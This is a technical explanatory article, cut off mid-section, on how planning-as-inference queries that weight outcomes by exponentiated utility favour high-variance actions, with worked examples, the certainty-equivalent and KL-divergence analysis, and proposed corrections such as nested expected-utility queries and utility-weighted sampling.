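# Wishful thinking in probabilistic planning: why conditioning on high utility favours high-variance actions

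## Planning by conditioning on a good outcome

Planning as inference is a family of methods that use ordinary probability theory to choose actions. The planner is a program with a model of what each available action may lead to. It assumes that the outcome was good, computes how probable each action is under that assumption, and picks an action from the resulting distribution. The idea has roots in work from the late 1980s, and researchers in machine learning, control engineering and neuroscience have adopted it. It has a known fault called wishful thinking. When the outcome of an action depends partly on luck, assuming a good outcome also means assuming good luck, so the program favours gambles.

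Like medical diagnosis, this kind of planning reasons from an effect back to its likely cause. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, propose it as a theory of how the brain makes deliberate choices. In their theory, the brain assumes that reward will arrive and works out which course of action best explains it. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, describes goals as "mental observations" of the future. His example is a person who walks past an advertisement for ice cream and pictures eating one later. Inference treats the imagined event as an observed fact and fills in the steps that lead to it.

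A commuter can cycle or take the bus, and before considering whether she will arrive on time, she gives each a probability of one half. This starting distribution is the action prior, p(a). Cycling gets her to work on time nine mornings in ten, and the bus six in ten. If we draw 1,000 mornings from the model, she cycles on about 500, arriving on time on 450 of them, and takes the bus on about 500, arriving on time on 300. Discarding the late mornings leaves 750, of which 450 are cycling mornings, so a planner that samples from this distribution will cycle 60 per cent of the time.

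Suppose instead that the commuter usually takes the bus, with a prior of four fifths on doing so. The same count leaves 660 mornings, 180 of them cycling, so the planner cycles on 27 per cent of days, although neither journey has changed. This pull towards actions that were already common under the prior is called prior bias. It is separate from wishful thinking and would occur even if luck played no part.

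### A query in three lines

Most outcomes are good or bad by degrees. Utility, U, is a number saying how good an outcome is. Expected utility, E[U|a], is the average of U over the outcomes that action a may have, with each outcome counted according to its probability. To plan with utilities, a programmer gives every sample a weight instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. In a probabilistic programming language, where programs draw random values and the system works out the distribution of the results, the planner takes three lines:

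```
a ~ p(a)                 # sample an action from the action prior
x ~ P(x | a)             # sample an outcome of that action
factor exp(α · U(x))     # weight the pair by how good the outcome is
```

A program like this is called a query. It samples actions and outcomes, weights the samples, and returns the resulting distribution over actions. The query multiplies the probability of each sample by a non-negative weight called a factor, and exp(αU) is the exponentiated-utility factor. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly utility affects the choice of action. When α = 0, every weight is 1, so the query returns the action prior.

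If three actions have equal prior probability and certain outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, their weights with α = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 9.0, 24.5 and 66.5 per cent. With α = 3, the best action's probability is 95 per cent.

### From success events to the optimality variable

Strict conditioning requires an event that either happened or did not, and a weight of 7.39 is not a probability. Analysts first encountered this problem in influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities. As Toussaint recounts, they replaced the utility with a random "success event" whose probability is proportional to the utility, then conditioned on success.

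Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, extended the approach to plans that unfold over time. He treated actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computed their distribution conditional on reaching a goal state within a specified number of steps. This allowed planners to use any of the algorithms that statisticians had developed over decades for inferring hidden variables. Toussaint reports that Raiko and Tornio arrived at the same idea independently and called it "optimistic inference control", a name that fits the method's tendency toward wishful thinking.

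Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, criticised Attias's method because the user has to fix the number of steps by hand and because the most probable sequence of actions need not be the one with the highest expected reward. Their method looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state the planner may reach. They imagined a mixture of processes of every possible length T, each giving a reward only at its last step, and assigned length T the probability γ^T(1−γ), where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. In this mixture, the probability of seeing the reward equals (1−γ) times the expected discounted return, where the return is the total reward collected over one run. So the policy that makes reward most probable also has the highest expected return. This result depends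 on rescaling reward to lie between 0 and 1 and using it directly as a probability, with no exponential.

Toussaint and Storkey tested the method on a 100 by 100 maze in which each action had a one-in-five chance of causing a random move. It found the same policies as two standard algorithms wherever the planner was at all likely to go, with fewer evaluations of the model. They warned against making much of this saving because it came from knowing the starting square, which the standard algorithms could also exploit. Toussaint later conceded that for simple problems they had built a "rather fancy, complicated new theory" and ended up with a classical algorithm. He expected the method to offer gains in harder problems, where the planner can observe only part of the state or the model has many interacting variables.

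*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial that gathers about a decade of earlier work, states the exponential most clearly. It adds a binary "optimality variable" to each step of a plan. The variable equals 1 when the step is optimal, and the probability of that value is exp(r), where r is the reward for the step and serves as the utility. Conditioning on the variable being 1 multiplies the probability of every sample by exp(r), as the third line of the query does with α = 1. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* does the same with cost, using a binary "task variable" with probability exp(−ηC), where C is the cost and η is a constant comparable to an inverse temperature in physics.

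Since no probability exceeds 1, exp(r) can be a probability only if no reward is above zero. Levine notes in a footnote that if the rewards have an upper bound, one can subtract the largest from all of them. Subtracting a constant c from every utility multiplies every weight by exp(−αc), which cancels when the weights are divided by their total. In the example above, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. With α = 1 the weights become 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which are valid probabilities, and dividing by their sum gives 9.0, 24.5 and 66.5 per cent as before. Levine also points out that one can drop the optimality variable and keep exp(r) as a plain factor without changing the inference.

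Levine admits that the exponential may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". It is convenient for plans of several steps because the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product with one factor per step, which inference algorithms can use. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. If they are deterministic, the course of events with the highest total reward is also the most probable, and the probability of other courses falls exponentially as their total reward decreases.

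Two of Levine's conventions can confuse a reader who moves between papers. He assumes a uniform action prior because any other prior can go into the reward, since p(a)exp(r) equals exp(r + log p(a)). He also uses α as a temperature, with the weight exp(r/α), so a large α makes the choice more random, whereas here it makes the choice less random.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Reusing algorithms is one reason to plan by inference. Another is that a query returns a distribution, so a planner can sample an action instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, one commenter argued that the peak of a model's distribution may not be the best action in the real world, because the model may be wrong. The commenter suggested that a planner should instead condition on its constraints and sample, and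 said this would give actions that are very likely to be good enough and very unlikely to be bad. A user called jessicat agreed that this was a good way to make a "fuzzy satisficer" (a satisficer settles for a good enough option).

How mild such a chooser is depends on α. In the three-action example, it takes the worst action 9 per cent of the time at α = 1 and about 0.2 per cent of the time at α = 3, where it is close to a maximiser. Sampling also doesn't protect against a distribution that favours the wrong actions, which the rest of the reply discussed.

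### Two questions from 2015

The writer was almost certainly Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who now posts on the same site as jessicata. The entry *Jessica Taylor* in a directory of computer scientists lists a personal site whose address spells out the older username.

Taylor asked the other commenter how to write a planning query that avoids "wishful thinking", and how to extend it to a sequence of decisions without nested queries. She wrote that with a factor of exp(αU) on utility, a planner will tend to pick actions whose results vary widely, because it also infers that everything outside its control went well enough for those actions to succeed.

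What she wanted in place of the simple query appears in another thread of that year, among the comments on Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a post about the pace of research on safe AI. An agent with rationality parameter α should take action a with probability proportional to

p(a) · exp(α · E[U|a]).

The exponential now applies to the expected utility of the action, whereas the three-line query applies it to the utility of each sampled outcome. The two give the same result if every outcome is certain; otherwise they differ, and the three-line query favours riskier actions.

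Under the formula, the odds between two actions a and b must equal their prior odds multiplied by exp(α(E[U|a] − E[U|b])), and no other property of the actions may affect them. For example, an action that yields 10 for certain and an action that yields 0 or 20 with equal probability both have an expected utility of 10, so with equal priors they must be equally probable at every value of α. A proposed correction can therefore be tested by changing the spread of an action's outcomes while holding its expected utility fixed. If the action probabilities change, the correction does not satisfy the formula.

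Taylor defended the standard against an alternative in the same thread. Another commenter preferred to squash utility into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and use the result as the probability of success, which works even when utility has no upper bound. Taylor objected that this takes little account of very high or very low utilities and does not treat actions with the same expected utility alike. The other commenter disagreed on the second point, but Taylor was right, because the average of a squashed utility depends on how the outcomes are spread, not only on E[U|a].

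Her formula deliberately does not make the planner strictly maximise expected utility. She explained that agents with limited computing power do not always take the best action, and the formula reflects this. A higher α brings the agent closer to always taking the best action, but can require more computation. For example, rejection sampling draws an action and an outcome, keeps the pair with a probability equal to its weight, and otherwise starts again. If one action in a thousand is much better than the others, then at high α the program keeps only about one sample in a thousand.

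The formula also keeps any bias in the prior, because it still includes p(a). If the prior favours the worse of two actions by four to one, the better action becomes more probable only when α times the difference in expected utility exceeds log 4, about 1.39. A planner can therefore meet Taylor's standard exactly and still choose a worse action because the prior favours it. The standard does rule out preferring an action because its outcomes vary.

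Her second question arises because the obvious way to follow the formula is a nested query, which runs one query inside another. The inner query computes E[U|a], and the outer one weights the action by exp(αE[U|a]). Probabilistic languages permit this. *Inference about inference* explains that a query in the language Church is an ordinary function, so it can appear anywhere a function can, including inside another query. Modellers use this to represent one person reasoning about another's reasoning.

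The computation is manageable for a single decision. With several decisions, the expected utility of today's action depends on tomorrow's choice, which needs its own query, and that query depends in turn on the next day's choice. With four actions and three possible outcomes at each step, ten steps give 12^10 branches, about 62 billion, unless the program reuses results for states it has already evaluated.

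Taylor had some reason to think that substitutes requiring less computation exist. She imagined a coin toss that decides whether a hard logic puzzle will have a solution, an inner query that generates a puzzle of the chosen kind, and a player who must say which kind it is. Modelling this in full means solving the puzzle. But a player who is bad at such puzzles learns almost nothing from looking at it and may as well answer "50 per cent". A single flat query could produce that answer with almost no computation. She offered this as a direction for research and had no general method for flattening a nested plan.

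## Why exponentiated utility favours risky actions

To find the total weight that the three-line query gives an action, we add up the weighted probabilities of all its outcomes:

p(a) · Σₓ P(x|a) · exp(αU(x)) = p(a) · E[exp(αU)|a].

Taylor's formula instead gives p(a) · exp(αE[U|a]), with the average taken before the exponential.

The order of averaging and exponentiating matters because the exponential curve bends upwards. Suppose an action yields a utility of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and α = 1. The average utility is 1, and its exponential is 2.72. The two outcomes have weights of 1 and 7.39, which average 4.19. This is higher than 2.72 because the better outcome's weight is 4.67 above that value, while the worse outcome's is only 1.72 below it.

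Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves that bend upwards, covers every case. For any positive α,

E[exp(αU)|a] / exp(αE[U|a]) = E[exp(α(U − E[U|a]))|a] ≥ 1,

and the ratio equals 1 only when the action's utility does not vary. This ratio is the amount by which the query inflates the action's weight. Because the query divides all the weights by their total, any inflation that every action shares will cancel. If each action's utility is its own average plus the same random noise, the query and the formula agree exactly. The query goes wrong when some actions have more variable outcomes than others.

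Levine acknowledges in his tutorial that an agent planning this way "might take actions that have extremely high risk" as long as they have some chance of a high reward. He concludes that the standard model is often a poor fit when chance affects what happens next.

### A safe payment against a long shot

Suppose a planner chooses between two actions with equal prior probability. The safe action always gives a utility of 1. The gamble gives a utility of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.5, half that of the safe action.

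In 1,000 samples with α = 1, about 500 are safe, each with a weight of 2.72, for a total of 1,359. About 450 are losing gambles with a weight of 1 each. The remaining 50 or so are winning gambles with a weight of 148.4 each, for a total of 7,421, which is 80 per cent of the weight of all the samples. The query therefore picks the gamble with probability 0.853, where Taylor's formula would give 0.378. Among the gambling samples alone, the winners hold 94.3 per cent of the weight, so the chance of winning is 0.943 under the query's distribution, although the real chance is 0.1.

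A planner that acted on this query would get an average utility of 0.57, which is worse than choosing at random (0.75) or following the formula (0.81). The average utility in the query's weighted samples is much higher, at 4.17.

Lowering α looks like an easy remedy, and the table shows what it does.

| α | Probability of the gamble under the query | Probability of the gamble under the formula | Chance of winning in the query's distribution |
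|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.491 | 0.488 | 0.155 |
| 0.162 | 0.489 | 0.480 | 0.200 |
| 0.302 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.853 | 0.378 | 0.943 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.182 | above 0.999 |

The query makes the safe action more likely than the gamble only when α is below about 0.302, and even then the gamble's probability never falls below 48.9 per cent, a minimum it reaches at α ≈ 0.162. At α = 0.1 the query gives nearly the same probabilities as the formula because both choose almost at random. A user can make the planner as decisive as she likes under the formula by raising α, but under the query the planner is nearly neutral about risk only when it is indecisive.

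### How much the query pays for spread

Economists compare gambles by their certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed payoff that an agent would find equally desirable. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, gives its form for an exponential utility, which in the notation used here is

C(a) = (1/α) · log E[exp(αU)|a].

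The query's weight for an action is then p(a) · exp(αC(a)), which is Taylor's formula with C(a) in place of E[U|a]. At α = 1 the gamble's certainty equivalent is 2.76, so the query treats a gamble worth 0.5 on average like a guaranteed payment of 2.76. (O'Donoghue writes τ for 1/α. His text places neutrality about risk at τ → 0, but by his own formula it lies at the other end, where τ is very large.)

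For small α, the certainty equivalent has a simple approximation, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work on risk:

C(a) = E[U|a] + (α/2) · Var[U|a] + terms in α² and higher powers.

The expression above comes from expanding exp(αU) as 1 + αU + α²U²/2 + …, averaging each term, taking the logarithm and dividing by α. In the logarithm, the coefficient of α² is half the variance. If the utility has a normal distribution, the higher terms of the logarithm vanish and the expression is exact. In that case, under the query, an extra unit of variance counts as much as α/2 extra units of expected utility.

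The gamble has a variance of 2.25. At α = 0.1, the mean and variance terms give 0.613, close to the true value of 0.629. At α = 1, they give 1.63, far below the true value of 2.76, and the next two terms raise the sum past it, to 3.13 and then 4.20. For this gamble, the series converges only when α is below about 0.77.

The term after the variance measures how lopsided the outcomes are, and it can have a large effect. The gamble's mirror image is an action that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Both have an expected utility of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25. At α = 1 the query gives the gamble a weight of 15.74 and the mirror image a weight of 2.45, while an action that yields 0.5 for certain gets 1.65. So the query overrates both risky actions, but it overrates the one with a rare large gain much more than the one with a rare large loss. Subtracting (α/2) · Var[U|a]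 from the certainty equivalent would not correct this. The gamble's value would be 1.63, still more than the safe action's 1, and the mirror image's would drop to −0.23.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), which develops a theory of decisions under limited computing effort, describes how C(a) approaches the action's average utility as α approaches zero. As α grows without limit, C(a) approaches the highest utility the action could produce, however improbable. When α is large enough, the query therefore ranks a one-in-a-million chance of utility 5 above a guaranteed 4.99.

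### Optimism as a choice of belief

A mathematical identity explains why the name "wishful thinking" is accurate. Let q be any belief about the outcome of action a, meaning any distribution over its outcomes. Then

C(a) = the maximum over q of { E_q[U] − KL(q‖P)/α },

where E_q[U] is the average utility under that belief and P is the model's actual distribution, P(x|a). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they match. The query therefore scores an action as if the planner could adopt any belief it liked about the outcome, at a cost of 1/α for each unit of departure from the true odds.

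In the example with α = 1, the accurate belief that the gamble wins one time in ten has no penalty and scores 0.5. Certainty of winning scores 5 minus a penalty of 2.30, or 2.70. The best score comes from believing that the gamble wins with probability 0.943. The average utility is then 4.71 and the penalty is 1.96, which leaves 2.76, the certainty equivalent.

The proof takes one substitution. Let r be the belief proportional to P(x|a) · exp(αU(x)). This is the distribution over outcomes that the query itself returns once it has chosen the action. Putting r into the definition of the divergence gives, for every q,

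E_q[U] − KL(q‖P)/α = C(a) − KL(q‖r)/α.

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the maximum is C(a), and only q = r reaches it.

Economists have derived the same expression from a model of how people make decisions. In *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2024) model a person who chooses an action and a belief together. She maximises her expected utility under the chosen belief minus a constant δ times the distance between that belief and her prior. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each action's value is δ log E[exp(u/δ)], which is the certainty equivalent above with δ = 1/α. She then takes the action with the highest value, whereas the query samples an action.

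In this model a person can hold a different belief for each action, and the beliefs may contradict one another. The same is true of a query. Suppose a planner can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline and take 3 for certain, and a correct bet on a fair coin pays 4. Declining has the highest expected utility, 3 against 2. At α = 1, with equal priors, the query returns each bet 37 per cent of the time and declining only 27 per cent of the time. In the weighted samples where the planner bets, the coin matches its bet 98 per cent of the time, whether it bets on heads or tails. Burgh and Melo use the same payoffs with a different measure of distance, and find that the person is indifferent among the three options and certain of winning whichever bet she makes.

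They also write that a wishful thinker will choose the riskiest alternative. This is true by their measure of risk, which is the value of the action itself, but not if "riskiest" means most variable. When δ is large, a low enough average can outweigh any given spread. At α = 0.1 the query still favours the safe payment.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* suggests another way to read the formula, in which C is the value of a set of options to an agent with a limited ability to steer towards the good ones, and α measures that ability. A plain average is the right way to value events that nobody can influence. The three-line query applies the same α to the action and the outcome, so it treats a dice roll as another of the planner's decisions. Taylor's formula applies α only to the action and takes a plain average over the dice rolls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*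 (2026) makes much the same point about plans that unfold over time, where the agent implicitly assumes that it can influence what the environment does.

### Unknown facts left outside the average

A programmer who understands all this may compute an expected utility inside the program and still go wrong. An outcome can depend on chance and also on some fact that the planner does not know, which we can call θ. Suppose the program draws θ at random, averages the utility over chance events to get E[U|a,θ], and applies the factor exp(αE[U|a,θ]). The query still weights the draws of θ, so it favours values of θ that would make the action pay. Each action ends up with probability proportional to

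p(a) · E_θ[exp(αE[U|a,θ])],

and the exponential is still inside an average.

Replacing the gamble with a slot machine that is generous with probability 0.1 shows the size of the effect. A generous machine pays 10 half the time, and any other machine pays nothing, so the expected utility is again 0.5. With α = 1 and the same safe alternative, the three-line query plays the machine 99.8 per cent of the time. The program with the inner average assigns a value of 5 to a generous machine and 0 to any other. These are the payoffs of the original gamble, so the program plays 85.3 per cent of the time. The formula gives 37.8 per cent. The inner average removes the optimism about individual plays but not about whether the machine is generous.

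Statisticians call uncertainty about θ epistemic and the randomness of each play aleatoric. In O'Donoghue's example of a biased coin, repeated tosses reveal the bias but never make the next toss predictable.

The distinction matters because optimism about θ is sometimes useful. O'Donoghue's K-learning algorithm deliberately seeks epistemic risk. It tries actions whose value is uncertain and learns from the results, which gives it a provable limit on regret, the reward lost by not knowing the best policy from the start. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) gives a simple case in which optimism about one uncertain option makes the policy choose it more often until the uncertainty is gone. A planner that acts only once can't use what it learns in a later decision, and optimism about dice teaches a planner nothing, however often it plays.

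Even in repeated problems, too much optimism can increase regret. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis study an objective that, like the program above, exponentiates the expected return under each possible model of the environment and then averages over the models. They tested it in a small grid world, with about 100 runs for each setting of the risk parameter. Regret rose as the setting became more risk-taking, and they describe the risk-taking policy as "over-exploring" in one sense. Instead of fixing the parameter, O'Donoghue either tunes it to reduce regret or lowers it on a schedule.

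The inner average can even create a bias where the three-line query has none. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961. People bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes of black and white balls, but they know the mix in only one box. Most bet on the known box, and most stay with it when the winning colour changes. Suppose the known box is half black, every mix in the other box is equally probable, and a win is worth 5. At α = 1, the three-line query chooses each box half the time, because a ball from either box has an even chance of winning. The program with the inner average chooses the unknown box about 71 per cent of the time, whichever colour wins.

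### Conditioning on a threshold

A planner can drop the exponential and condition on utility exceeding a threshold, as the commuter did when she counted only the mornings when she arrived on time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats this as a separate operation from weighting by an exponential, though a closely related one.

Suppose one action's utility has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another's has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. With a threshold of 3, the steadier action succeeds 2.3 per cent of the time and the more variable one 15.9 per cent, so a planner with equal priors picks the more variable action 87 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0, the success rates are 84.1 and 50 per cent, and the planner picks the steadier action 63 per cent of the time. The planner favours the more variable action only when the threshold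 is above 1.5, whereas exponentiated utility favours it at every α above 0.25.

Greater spread makes unusually good and unusually bad outcomes more likely, so it helps an action reach a threshold it usually misses but makes it more likely to miss one it usually clears. If both actions had a mean of 1, a threshold of 3 would still favour the more variable one and a threshold of 0 the steadier one. Threshold conditioning can therefore make a planner too cautious or too bold, whereas the exponential with a positive α can only make it too bold.

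Even a low threshold ignores how bad a failure is. With a threshold of 0, a utility of −1,000 counts the same as −0.1. Conditioning on success introduces no risk bias when success is all that matters. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an action's expected utility is its chance of success, and conditioning multiplies p(a) by that chance.

Burgh and Melo find a similar cut-off, which they call cognitive censorship, in their model of people. Under some measures of distance, a wishful thinker gives zero probability to every outcome at or below a certain utility. The Kullback–Leibler divergence never produces this cut-off, because exp(αU) is always positive. Bad outcomes can still become very improbable in the query's distribution.

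### An error or a taste for risk

A defender of the query can reply that it makes no mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone with consistent preferences among gambles acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. For a person who likes risk, that function bends upwards, as exp(αU) does. Howard and Matheson used exponential utility in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) to work out how to maximise the certainty equivalent of a stream of rewards for a decision maker whose attitude to risk stays constant. O'Donoghue points out that, apart from linear utility, the exponential is the only utility function for which the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent payoffs equals the sum of their certainty equivalents.

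Burgh and Melo further support the defender by proving that a wishful thinker makes the same choices as a person with accurate beliefs and a suitably transformed utility function. Nobody can therefore tell the two apart from their choices alone.

The defence works when U is a quantity such as money or points in a game, and the user likes risk to the degree that α implies. It fails when U is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which already includes the user's attitude to risk. If she rates nothing at 0, the safe payment at 1 and the prize at 5, she would give up the safe payment only for at least a one-in-five chance of winning the prize. At α = 1, the query ranks the gamble above the safe payment as soon as the chance of winning exceeds 1.2 per cent, so it contradicts her stated preferences whenever that chance is between 1.2 and 20 per cent.

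Another problem with the defence is that α in the query controls both how much the planner likes risk and how reliably it picks the option it prefers. These are separate matters, and a planner could have a setting for each. With only α, a user who raises it to get more consistent choices also gets more risk-taking. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that exact inference resembles conventional risk-seeking control without matching it, and proposes a method with a parameter that lets a designer choose an attitude to risk, from risk-averse through neutral to risk-seeking.

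In the simple query, the attitude to risk can even change without anyone intending it. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes control by inference as inherently "risk seeking". Its algorithm re-estimates α as it improves its plan. As the average cost falls, α rises and the plan becomes more risk-seeking.

The clearest evidence against the defence is in the beliefs. A person who enjoys long shots knows that she will probably lose, but the query's distribution has her winning 94.3 per cent of the time. Burgh and Melo suggest that data on beliefs, combined with data on choices, could distinguish people who enjoy long shots from wishful thinkers, and by that standard the query fits wishful thinking. If the program uses only the chosen action, the false belief does no further harm. But a forecast taken from the same weighted samples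 will predict a prize that arrives only one time in ten, and in a plan of many steps the later actions depend on such forecasts.

### Two tests for a planning query

By Taylor's standard, changing the spread of an action's outcomes around a fixed average should not change the choice. If one action is worth m for certain and another is worth m + s or m − s with equal probability, the three-line query multiplies the weight of the variable action, relative to the certain one, by (exp(αs) + exp(−αs))/2. At α = 1, this factor is 1.54 when s = 1 and 3.76 when s = 2. For the earlier pair of actions, 10 for certain against an even chance of 0 or 20, it is about 11,000, so the query chooses the gamble more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

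The test should include lopsided outcomes as well as a symmetrical spread, because a correction that subtracts only the variance term will nearly pass when s is small but fail on a rare jackpot. It should also vary the source of the variation, because a program that averages over chance events but leaves θ outside the average passes when the variation comes from a coin toss and fails when it comes from an unknown fact. For a threshold query, a tester should try averages on both sides of the threshold, since the bias changes direction there.

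The rescaling test multiplies every utility by the same positive number c, which has the same effect as multiplying α by c. Under Taylor's formula, the logarithm of the odds between actions a and b is

log(p(a)/p(b)) + cα(E[U|a] − E[U|b]).

This is a straight line when plotted against c. With equal priors, the preferred action is the same whatever units the user picks for utility. For the gamble against the safe payment at α = 1, the formula gives −0.05, −0.5 and −1.5 when c is 0.1, 1 and 3. The three-line query gives −0.04, 1.76 and 9.70 for the same values of c, and the preferred action changes at c ≈ 0.302.

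If the priors are unequal, the tester has to subtract the logarithm of the prior odds first, because prior bias can also make the favourite change as c grows. The rescaling test can catch faults that the spread test misses, such as a query that uses utility itself as the factor. Spread doesn't affect that query, but rescaling leaves its odds unchanged when they should move along the line. Adding a constant to every utility cannot expose the exponential, because the constant cancels.

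## Correcting the query for a single decision

A query returns each action with probability proportional to its prior probability times its average weight. A programmer can therefore correct the three-line query by changing the factor so that its average for each action is equal or close to the exp(αE[U|a]) that Taylor's formula requires.

The table compares the proposals on the earlier example, in which the safe action yields 1 and the gamble yields 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The priors are equal and α = 1.

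| Factor | Average weight of action a | Probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated utility (the three-line query) | E[exp(αU)\|a] | 0.853 |
| Exponential of an exact average | exp(αE[U\|a]) | 0.378 |
| Exponential of the average of four samples | E[exp(αU/4)\|a]⁴ | 0.472 |
| Utility itself | E[U\|a] | 0.333 |
| Product of five sampled utilities | E[U\|a]⁵ | 0.030 |
| Product of a Poisson number of sampled utilities | exp(α(E[U\|a] − 1)) | 0.378 |
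| Sigmoid of utility | E[sigmoid(U)\|a] | 0.429 |

### Averaging before exponentiating

The most direct correction computes the expected utility in a nested query and then applies the exponential:

```
a ~ p(a)
m = average of U(x) over x ~ P(x | a)     # inner query
factor exp(α · m)
```

*Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* implements the corrected query in WebPPL, a probabilistic language based on JavaScript. The agent draws an action at random. An inner query goes through every state the action could lead to and averages the utilities, which are −10 for a bad state, 6 for a good one and 8 for a spectacular one. The outer query weights the action by the exponential of α times that average. When the outcomes are few enough to list, the result is exact and takes one pass over the outcomes for each action.

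Most models have too many outcomes to list, so the inner query has to estimate the average from samples. The program then uses this estimate as an ordinary variable in the outer query, which is one of several kinds of nesting that Rainforth (2018) distinguishes in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*. Random errors in the estimate of m inflate the weight, just as variable outcomes do in the three-line query. Rainforth shows that if the number of inner samples stays fixed, running the outer query for longer cannot reduce the error below a certain level.

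The numbers of inner and outer samples must both grow to remove the error. In Rainforth's analysis, the best schedule increases the number of inner samples in proportion to the square root of the number of outer samples. The mean squared error then falls as T^(−2/3), where T is the total number of samples, compared with 1/T in ordinary sampling. Cutting the mean squared error to a hundredth therefore takes 1,000 times as many samples, rather than 100 times.

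For this particular factor we can calculate the bias exactly. Taylor considered a program that draws a fixed number of outcomes and averages their utilities inside the exponential:

```
a ~ p(a)
repeat for i = 1 to n:  x_i ~ P(x | a)
factor exp(α · (U(x_1) + … + U(x_n)) / n)
```

The draws are independent, so the average weight is E[exp(αU/n)|a]ⁿ. This equals exp(αC(a)), where C(a) is now the certainty equivalent at a risk parameter of α/n. Averaging over n samples thus divides the planner's appetite for risk by n but leaves its decisiveness at α, whereas in the three-line query α sets both.

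With one sample, the program picks the gamble 85 per cent of the time. This falls to 62 per cent with two samples, 52 with three and 47 with four, so the safe action becomes more likely than the gamble at four samples. The three-line query made the safe action more likely only when α was below about 0.302, and 1/4 is the first of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 below that value. The program picks the gamble 41 per cent of the time with ten samples and 38.0 per cent with a hundred, compared with 37.8 per cent under the formula.

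The remaining error in the logarithm of an action's weight is about α²Var[U|a]/(2n). For the gamble, reducing this error below 0.01 takes about 114 samples at α = 1 and about 1,000 at α = 3, because the number of samples needed grows with the square of α. Taylor objected to this program on the grounds that nobody can say in advance how many samples are enough, and that no finite number gives the exact formula.

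In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) criticise a published program for a pursuit game that replaced a nested query with a single sample from it. In their simplified version, Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55 per cent of the time. Her best policy is to always go to the second bar, where she avoids him 55 per cent of the time. The single-sample program lets her choose as though she had already seen where Bob went, so she picks the second bar 55 per cent of the time and, inside the model, never meets him. If she chose bars with those probabilities without knowing where Bob went, she would avoid him 50.5 per cent of the time.

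### Utility as the factor

If utility is never negative, a programmer can drop the exponential and use utility itself as the weight:

```
a ~ p(a)
x ~ P(x | a)
factor U(x)
```

An action's average weight is then E[U|a], whatever the spread of its outcomes. The gamble has half the expected utility of the safe action, so it gets probability 1/3 and the safe action gets 2/3. Each sample needs only one outcome, because that outcome's utility is an unbiased estimate of E[U|a]. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows more generally that when a program uses the inner query's output only to weight the outer query, the estimates converge at the ordinary rate with a fixed amount of inner computation.

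Decision analysts were using this factor in the 1990s. In *Decision Analysis by Augmented Probability Simulation*, Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua (1999) sample actions and outcomes from an artificial distribution proportional to utility times probability. They then look for the action that appears most often, rather than acting on a random draw, because that action has the highest expected utility.

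One of their examples is a physician who must decide whether to treat patients who show a symptom and whether to treat patients who don't, which gives four possible policies. A sample of 1,000 draws correctly identified the best policy, which is to treat only patients with the symptom. The probabilities and utilities they list give that policy an expected utility of 6.76, compared with 6.41 for the second-best policy, never treating anyone. The query therefore returns the best policy 30.1 per cent of the time and the second-best 28.5 per cent. With a gap this small, a fresh sample of 1,000 independent draws would put the wrong policy first about one time in four.

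The weakness comes from using ratios. An action with 5 per cent more expected utility gets only 5 per cent more probability, and a planner with this factor has no α to raise. Adding a constant to the utilities flattens the distribution further, although the best action stays the same. Bielza and colleagues add one in another example, the scheduling of stem-cell collections for cancer patients, because costs and penalties make the original utility negative. If we add 10 to both utilities in the safe-versus-gamble example, the gamble's probability rises from 33 to 49 per cent.

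For a small problem, evaluating every action may be better than sampling actions. Bielza and colleagues' method used 100,000 iterations on a six-action decision about commissioning a nuclear reactor. About 1,000 simulations of each action would have been enough to compare expected utilities directly, and an exact calculation needed even less computation. A planner that has estimated E[U|a] for six actions can apply Taylor's formula with a calculator. Sampling actions becomes worthwhile when there are too many to evaluate one by one, as in their problem of setting four continuous water releases from two reservoirs, where even ten settings for each release would give 10,000 combinations.

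### Multiplying independent utilities

Taylor also mentioned a way to sharpen the distribution, which is to apply the utility factor n times with a newly sampled outcome each time:

```
a ~ p(a)
repeat n times:  x ~ P(x | a);  factor U(x)
```

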